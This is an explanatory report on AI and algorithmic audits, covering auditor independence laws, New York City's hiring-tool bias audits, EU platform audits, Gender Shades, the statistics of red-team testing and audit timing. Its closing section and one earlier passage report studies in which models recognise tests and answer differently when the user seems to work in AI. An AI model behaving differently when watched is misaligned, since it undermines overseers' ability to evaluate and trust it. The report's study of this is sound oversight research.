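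Registration under AB 1405 is weaker than a licence. Auditors must describe their methods and any certificates they hold, but the law does not require them to pass an exam. The agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint and may remove it from the registry. A developer that passed a lenient audit has no reason to complain, so the agency will depend on tips from others, such as the auditor's employees, whom the law protects against retaliation. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically meet the independence rules.

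Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study and recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition, which expects a bill in early 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from members of both parties, includes a part on independent verification. DLA Piper says the draft would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

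### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

The companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safeguards work, and to have an independent board committee oversee the findings and the response. But the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A company could keep its promise by hiring either a strict auditor with wide access or the firm that designed its safeguards. California's AB 1405 would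 forbid hiring the latter for audits of compliance with state law, but it may not cover checks on a voluntary promise.

Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit if accreditation became the norm. She recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start. This would take little effort and would help readers whichever firm does the assessment.

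### Evaluators inside the company

In a 12 September 2026 essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside frontier AI companies and check whether the slowdown was real. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

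Critics told Krywko that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may stop judging it impartially. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, described auditors who join the Friday drinks and find that the people they should criticise have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This can happen even if the company doesn't pay the auditors. The factory study gives the critics' objection some support, since auditors who returned to a factory they knew reported fewer violations.

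The two critics also objected to the redactions. Almost anything about an unreleased model could count as proprietary, and a finding may mean little without the details that support it. Edwards expects that decisions about what to redact will be political and commercial.

The main argument for embedded evaluators is that visiting evaluators see too little. For example, the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach at first had only transcripts OpenAI had selected. Someone who works at a company every day can notice which tests staff skip before a deadline and knows whom to ask about them. Chiodo himself says that auditors need "access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

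Even evaluators inside an AI company may not see how a model normally behaves. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The differences were small on average, but evaluators who test a model from a company account should also look at records of how it responds to ordinary users.

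Much of the danger comes from letting the company make every decision. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators, and replace individuals every year or two while the team kept its desks and access. The company could still redact the public report, but the evaluators would send the full text to a regulator, who could reverse redactions that hid a finding. Evaluators would still depend on the company for access, but not for their income or next assignment.

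### Comparing the remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists several current proposals, including certified private assessors, a single independent testing body, and a government body that would approve AI systems before release. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A narrow audit scope can have this effect even when the auditor is independent. The Center suggests this happened with New York City's law on hiring tools.

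Government auditors do not depend on the audited company for fees, and they can have legal powers to demand evidence. But they can be too few, poorly paid or under political pressure. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees has the best experimental support, provided that the two are combined and someone re-checks the audits. For AI, a regulator could charge every large developer a fee and pick each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified organisations without conflicts of interest. The fees would have to cover computing as well as salaries, so that auditors would not depend on free computing from the developer, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Developers could fairly object to an auditor who did not understand their systems, so the regulator could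 limit each draw to auditors with the right expertise.

Rotation, which requires clients to change auditors periodically, limits how long an auditor can profit from pleasing one client. It is a weak safeguard by itself, because a lenient auditor can expect other clients to hire it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. In AI, rotation would also lose scarce knowledge, since a new team may need months to understand a large developer. Replacing some of the audit team each year would keep more of that knowledge than replacing the whole organisation. Three former heads of the United States financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the country did not adopt it.

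Liability would make auditors pay for harm that a careless report helped to cause. In the earlier calculation, it raises the cost of discovery above $500,000. It works best when a court can trace the harm and the auditor or its insurer can afford the compensation. Most audit firms could pay only a small part of the damage from a billion-dollar catastrophe. Heavy liability might also drive small non-profits out of auditing, or lead auditors to write reports so cautious that nobody could rely on them.

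Accreditation tests whether auditors are competent and provides a way to remove those who cheat. Gujarat also accredited its auditors, but the system failed because nobody routinely checked whether their reports were accurate. Backchecks would therefore probably improve audits under the American laws more than a longer list of qualifications would. Illinois could start by having a second auditor repeat part of one randomly chosen audit each year, without changing who hires the first auditor.

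### Too few qualified auditors

All these remedies need auditors, but few auditors can examine a frontier developer. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column in the accounting press, argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist yet for frontier models. It also requires experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety, which few organisations have.

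Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. AI developers want to hire people with the same expertise. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of auditors further, since many of the best-qualified candidates have recently worked for a developer or hope to work for one.

Few companies are likely to meet the Illinois thresholds, so a handful of good teams might be enough for the state's first audits. But if only three organisations could do the work and one had a conflict with a given developer, random assignment would leave only two to choose from. Demand for auditors would rise quickly if other states or Congress copied the requirement.

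Accountants could form part of the audit workforce. They already know how to test internal controls and manage conflicts of interest, and AB 1405 makes it easy for them to enter the market. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body has begun offering a joint service with AIUC, an AI certification company. The service combines a standard check of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Teams that mix accountants and technical testers make sense because an accountant can check whether a company followed its testing procedure but may not notice that the test was too easy.

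Regulating auditors could limit their supply. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a university group. Lower fees for small organisations, or public money for training, would make it easier for new auditors to start.

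## What have audits of AI systems found and changed?

Audits have found large differences in how AI systems treat different groups of people, but there is little evidence that compulsory audits have led anyone to repair a system. The best-documented repairs followed a 2018 audit that no law required, *Gender Shades*, which tested face analysis software. Most of the evidence on compulsory audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which has required employers to publish audits of their hiring tools since July 2023.

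### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law covers automated employment decision tools, which score, rank or classify people who apply for a job or a promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias before they use it and every year after that. They must also post a summary of the latest results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

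New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact. A hiring method has a disparate impact if it disadvantages one group compared with another, whatever the employer intended. The auditor must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law does not require results by age or disability.

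The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use.

The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

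### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool screens 800 applicants for a sales job, and 100 of them did not state their race. An auditor would calculate the ratios for the other 700 like this:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
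|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

US agencies have long judged such figures by the four-fifths rule, which generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method harms a group. The tool would fail for Hispanic applicants, but if two more of them had advanced, their ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the tool would pass. The rule doesn't settle whether an employer has broken the law. The federal employment regulator has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*.

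The result also depends on which outcome the auditor compares. The invented welfare office's limit of 1.25 is the inverse of the four-fifths rule's 0.8 threshold (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). The office's system broke that limit, but if an auditor instead compared the shares of honest claimants whom the system left alone, 98% of citizens and 96% of foreign nationals, the impact ratio would be 0.98 and the same system would easily pass.

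Some hiring tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic, because employers set their own thresholds. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, the selection rates are 9% for men and 1% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.11.

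### Few employers published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the documents the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

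Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses.

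It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study does not show this. An audit may be missing for any of seven reasons:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
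- It sends notices to candidates by email or post, where researchers cannot see them.
- It posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit has broken the law. Calculating the compliance rate would require knowing how many employers needed an audit. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did.

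The employers' replies show how much the law's application depends on their own judgement. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Some employers also appear to have had audits done and withheld the results. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study in which several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

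An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to withhold it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger sum in court. Under the law, the employers whose results the public most needs to see therefore have the most reason to withhold them. Requiring employers to file every audit with the city would make bad results harder to hide, but a pass mark would not remove the incentive to hide them.

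### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software falls under the law.

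In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

This figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier study, in which nine of 386 ratios were low, because it counts reports with at least one low ratio rather than individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were distributed at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. A single low ratio in an audit may therefore reflect either real bias against a group or chance in a small group. Results from several years would help to distinguish the two.

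Such comparisons are seldom possible. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, replacing it, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers had not saved them. Some second-year audits also appeared to reuse data from the period covered by the first audit.

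### How missing data can change the result

A more basic weakness was that in 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, usually because applicants can choose not to state them. In several audits, this information was missing for well over half of the applicants. Auditors leave these applicants out when calculating the ratios, but must disclose how many there were.

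Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could change each ratio. For a given group, they assumed that everyone with missing information might belong to it. They then calculated its lowest possible selection rate by supposing that the tool had rejected all of them, and its highest by supposing that it had advanced all of them:

- Lowest rate = known members who advanced ÷ (known members + people with missing information)
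- Highest rate = (known members who advanced + people with missing information) ÷ (known members + people with missing information)

They divided both by the rate of the most selected group, which they left unchanged.

In the sales job example, 90 of 200 known Black applicants advanced, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 30% (90 ÷ 300) if none of them advanced, or as high as 63% (190 ÷ 300) if all of them did. The group with the highest selection rate advanced at 50%, so the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.90.

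Under this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. These figures show how many of the reassuring results depended on applicants whom the auditor left out, but they don't show that the tools were biased.

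The employer can usually narrow the range because it knows which of these applicants advanced, even if it does not know their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the rate at which applicants with missing information advanced. Suppose the tool had advanced 45 of the 100 applicants in this group. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 55 who were rejected would be Black, and in the best case, all 45 who advanced would be.

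| What the auditor assumes or knows | Lowest ratio for Black applicants | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the 100 applicants out | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any of the 100 may be Black, and nobody knows who advanced | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| The 100 have the same racial mix as the others | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Any of the 100 may be Black, and 45 of them advanced | 0.71 | 1.10 |

One extra number would rule out the most extreme possibilities without asking a single applicant for more personal data.

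### Audits that may not describe the employer

An employer can meet the law with an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the city's rules let auditors pool records from many employers that use the same tool. One employer might advance applicants who score above 50 and another only those above 90, so the combined figures may not match the results at either company. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

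They also found what they call silent duplicates, results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include some of the same underlying calculations. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data from several employers is legal and could explain the duplicates, but an applicant to JetBlue who read the report would probably assume the numbers were about JetBlue.

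Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does, because the tool plays no part in producing them. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

The impact ratio cannot be above 1 by definition, because it compares each group with the most selected group. But 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable figures, but it mostly removed results for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

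Despite these problems, some auditors and vendors made broad claims. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. This is consistent with other industries, where auditors whom the client chooses and pays tend to report fewer problems. It does not prove that the firm was lenient, since clients could have kept their failures private.

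### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, but it received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

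Complaints would probably be scarce even with a perfect helpline. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them, how much weight the employer gave the ranking, or whether the law covered the software. They would need to know all three to recognise a missing audit as a violation.

The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Some concerned the quality of the audit or its data, and others concerned the auditor's independence or how the employer posted the results. The department had written a workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither in these cases.

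The difference between 1 and 17 shows that the city's checks were weak. Nobody knows how many of the 17 were actual violations, because the department declined to investigate them fully. The 32 names came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of companies with published audits, so the city checked the most open employers and left out the much larger number that had posted nothing.

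Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and accepted another in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, check that employers repeat their audits every year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. However, it refused to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, saying that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first argument is weak, because a department that relies on complaints and receives few would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

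Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced 20% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. The firm would gain customers from stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's main findings agrees with that of DLA Piper, which advises the employers.

In 2026 the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department investigates. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, from October, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. That could reverse the department's refusal to look for violations, which it announced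 before he took over.

Employers' duties seem unchanged. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, still describes them as a yearly audit, a public summary and a notice to candidates. A separate law, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithms and hiring tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audits.

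### Did the law change hiring?

Nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because the published audits do not show which employers use the tools or how applicants fared before and after the law. They also do not show whether a low ratio led an employer to adjust its tool.

The law led some employers to stop using automated tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that this happened even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had dropped the tools for New York jobs. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software. Recruiters can be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

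Other lawmakers have borrowed only part of New York's approach. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants and employees about automated tools used in employment decisions, but not to audit them for bias. In discrimination suits, courts there may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. In Illinois, an amendment in force since January 2026 makes it illegal to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, so employers there can face legal consequences for biased results, which New York's audit law does not impose.

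### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires stronger follow-up to audits. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover much more than AI. Auditors check whether platforms meet duties such as assessing the risks their services pose to society, keeping a public archive of advertisements and offering recommendations that do not depend on profiling the user.

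Most of the first audit reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting tied for first place among the auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one duty out of 50 would get the same overall opinion as one that failed 30. The share of negative conclusions would distinguish those two platforms, but it gives a missing detail in the terms of service the same weight as a failure to assess risks to children, and it changes if the auditor divides a duty into smaller parts. The individual conclusions and the reasons for them are more useful than either summary.

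If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has a month to adopt a report setting out what it will do. If it will not follow a recommendation, it must explain why and what it will do instead. It must send this report and the audit report to the European Commission and publish both. Employers in New York have no such duty to respond to a bad result.

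It is harder to tell whether platforms changed because of the audits, since the Commission also investigates platforms directly and can fine them. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023, before the first audits were complete, so the audits did not start it. Every platform of this size needs an audit, so there are also no similar unaudited platforms for comparison.

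### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), the audit with the clearest record of leading companies to fix their systems, did not require a law or the companies' permission. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin tone, and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++.

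The products misclassified between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Their overall error rates, between 6% and 12%, made them seem fairly accurate.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

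| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and each reduced the gap. IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

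The comparison suggests that naming the companies made a difference, but it is not an experiment. The researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies may already have planned updates. They knew the kind of test they would face, and a company can raise its score on such photographs without improving as much on blurred security-camera images. Even so, coincidence seems an unlikely explanation for three large reductions in error within months of a public comparison.

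Several features of the audit probably helped. The researchers tested rival products on the same photographs, so customers could see that one company did worse than another. The result was easy to understand and attracted wide press coverage. The researchers also sent the companies the results before publication, giving them time to prepare a response. Security researchers similarly warn software makers about flaws before announcing them.

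Just as importantly, the companies that the audit embarrassed, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had built the models and could fix the fault by retraining them on more varied faces. Under Local Law 144, the duty falls on employers, most of which rent their tools from a vendor. An employer with a low ratio can complain to the vendor, change its cut-off or drop the tool, but it can't retrain the model. The law doesn't require the vendor to publish anything, and readers can't easily compare its product with a rival's because each report uses different applicants.

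The companies had also agreed, in effect, that misclassifying women was a fault, and fixing it did not conflict with their business because better accuracy could win them customers. A platform would be more resistant if auditors recommended that it show fewer of its most profitable posts. The fixes also did not settle whether anyone should use the software. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020, amid protests over racism in policing, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the features that guess a person's gender, but neither decision followed directly from a measured error rate.

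Researchers could run the original test because anyone could buy access to the products and send them photographs. Hiring tools are harder to test from outside, since an employer's version may be visible only to job applicants. Vendors could instead run the same set of invented applications through their tools under an independent auditor's supervision. The results would not replace data on real applicants, but employers could use them to compare products before choosing one, and the vendor that came last would have a reason to improve.

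## What can a passed audit not show?

A passed audit shows how one version of a system did on the cases the auditor tried. Even with an honest auditor and good access, the system may fail too rarely for the test to catch it, or it may change after the audit. It may also behave differently during testing, and it can meet the audit criterion without achieving the goal the criterion was meant to serve.

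### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose the welfare office uses a language model to read claimants' letters. An auditor gives the model 1,000 letters and counts a failure whenever it overlooks something serious, such as an eviction notice. The auditor finds no failures. This limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

If the model fails on a fraction p of letters and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time (ln is the natural logarithm):

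- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If an auditor runs n tests without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 letters, that limit is 0.3%. If a national agency ran the same model on a million letters a day, this result would be compatible with up to 3,000 serious oversights a day, though the real number might be far lower. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once a day, the auditor would need 3 million tests without a failure.

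*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses is only a first approximation, because it assumes independent uses and constant conditions.

The limit is much higher for small groups. Drug researchers apply the same rule to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 50 of the auditor's 1,000 letters were in a foreign language, the failure rate for those letters could be as high as 6% (3/50). At the national agency, 5% of a million letters would be 50,000, and 6% of those is 3,000, so all the failures that the clean test cannot rule out could affect foreign-language claimants. Auditors can lower the limit by testing more cases from small groups than their share of the population would require. Testing 1,000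 foreign-language letters would bring the limit for those letters down to 0.3% as well. To do this, the auditor must know who belongs to the group, and auditors of hiring tools often do not.

Test cases are also often not independent, because testers write many variations of the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 tests are about as informative as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is approximate, but similar prompts do make a clean result less informative.

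Kaur examined eight sets of test prompts for language models, the largest with 2,100 prompts. The table gives the chance that a model would complete a test with no failures, for three true failure rates.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |

Existing tests are good enough for common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. For rare and catastrophic failures, a search by skilled testers works better than more prompts. Suppose a team of experts could get dangerous output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tried and failed with a model, the odds that it was unsafe would fall ninefold. Now suppose a fixed list of prompts drew harmful output from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from an acceptable one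 once in 2,000. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results from the list to provide as much evidence.

These rates are illustrative. A team can learn its real success rate only by trying its methods on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says developers almost never report that rate. The whole search counts as one test, however many questions the team asks, because each question depends on the earlier answers.

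Another remedy is to forecast rare failures from common ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even if it had not done so in testing. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries to a much larger number of uses. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer, but they are too rough to certify a model against a strict limit. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, and the forecasts can change depending on which queries are in the test.

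### Updates after the audit

A yearly audit may describe a version of the model that nobody uses any more. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, three new models would come out before the next yearly audit.

Gomez and colleagues expect an audit's findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, partly because attackers find new ways around its safeguards even if the developer doesn't change the model. Findings about security controls and activity logs stay valid longer, and findings about who can stop a release stay valid longest. A single audit date therefore works much better for findings about a company's decision-making than for findings about its models.

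| Timing | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Slow changes in management, staffing and record-keeping | Anything that goes wrong and affects people before the next date |
| After set changes | Faults in a new version, a new threshold or a new use | Changes in who applies, and many small updates that never reach the trigger |
| Continuous monitoring | Sudden faults and gradual drift | Anything the monitor does not measure |

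Fixed audit dates are easy to plan for and enforce, since anyone can see when an audit is late. Re-auditing after a change puts the effort where it is most needed, but someone must define which changes count. If only "significant" changes count, the vendor decides what is significant, and it has a reason to call every update minor. A measurable trigger would be better. For example, the vendor could run each new version of the ranking model on the same 10,000 old claims and call the auditor if more than 100 of them moved into or out of the group selected for investigation.

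Continuous monitoring detects failures quickly only if they are easy to recognise. The welfare office can see immediately that the model has started selecting twice as many foreign nationals, but it learns how many of them were honest only when the investigations end. Rare failures also take time to find. If an update raised the letter-reading model's failure rate to 1 in 1,000, and staff checked 100 random letters a day, they would need about 30 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

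The three kinds of timing work best together, as Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act combines two of them for high-risk systems. Under the Act, Cen and Alur list an assessment before the system goes on the market, another after any substantial modification, and monitoring in between. Most of these assessments can be internal. For a third-party audit, the cheapest useful addition to a yearly review would be a short re-test after each trigger, covering only the criteria the change could affect.

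Even a short re-test needs enough prompts to detect a change in the failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved a 1% failure rate. An auditor who ran a few hundred prompts on both versions and found no clear difference would have learned very little about whether the update had helped.

### Models that respond to the tester

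Developers and outside evaluators already knew that models sometimes recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study, which found that leading models could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could, although they tended to mistake real use for a test.

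In a Transluce study of August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models answer somewhat differently when the user seems to work at an AI company. They gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were 70 well-known people in AI (with an emphasis on safety researchers), 70 invented people at the same organisations, 70 celebrities from outside AI and 70 invented members of the American public. The user's name, email address and job appeared where a coding assistant might normally find them.

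The researchers then compared the model's average response to each person with its average response to the general public. The largest group differences were for the well-known AI people:

| What the researchers measured | Average shift for well-known AI people |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said it would | −1.4 percentage points |
| Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
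| The grade it gave to an AI's answer, out of 10 | −0.11 points |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4.0 percentage points |
| How often it reasoned about borderline requests | +10 percentage points |

On average, Claude refused borderline requests about as often for this group as for the public. The shifts for the invented AI employees went in the same direction but were smaller.

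Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 percentage points. In tests of 24 models from six families, confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

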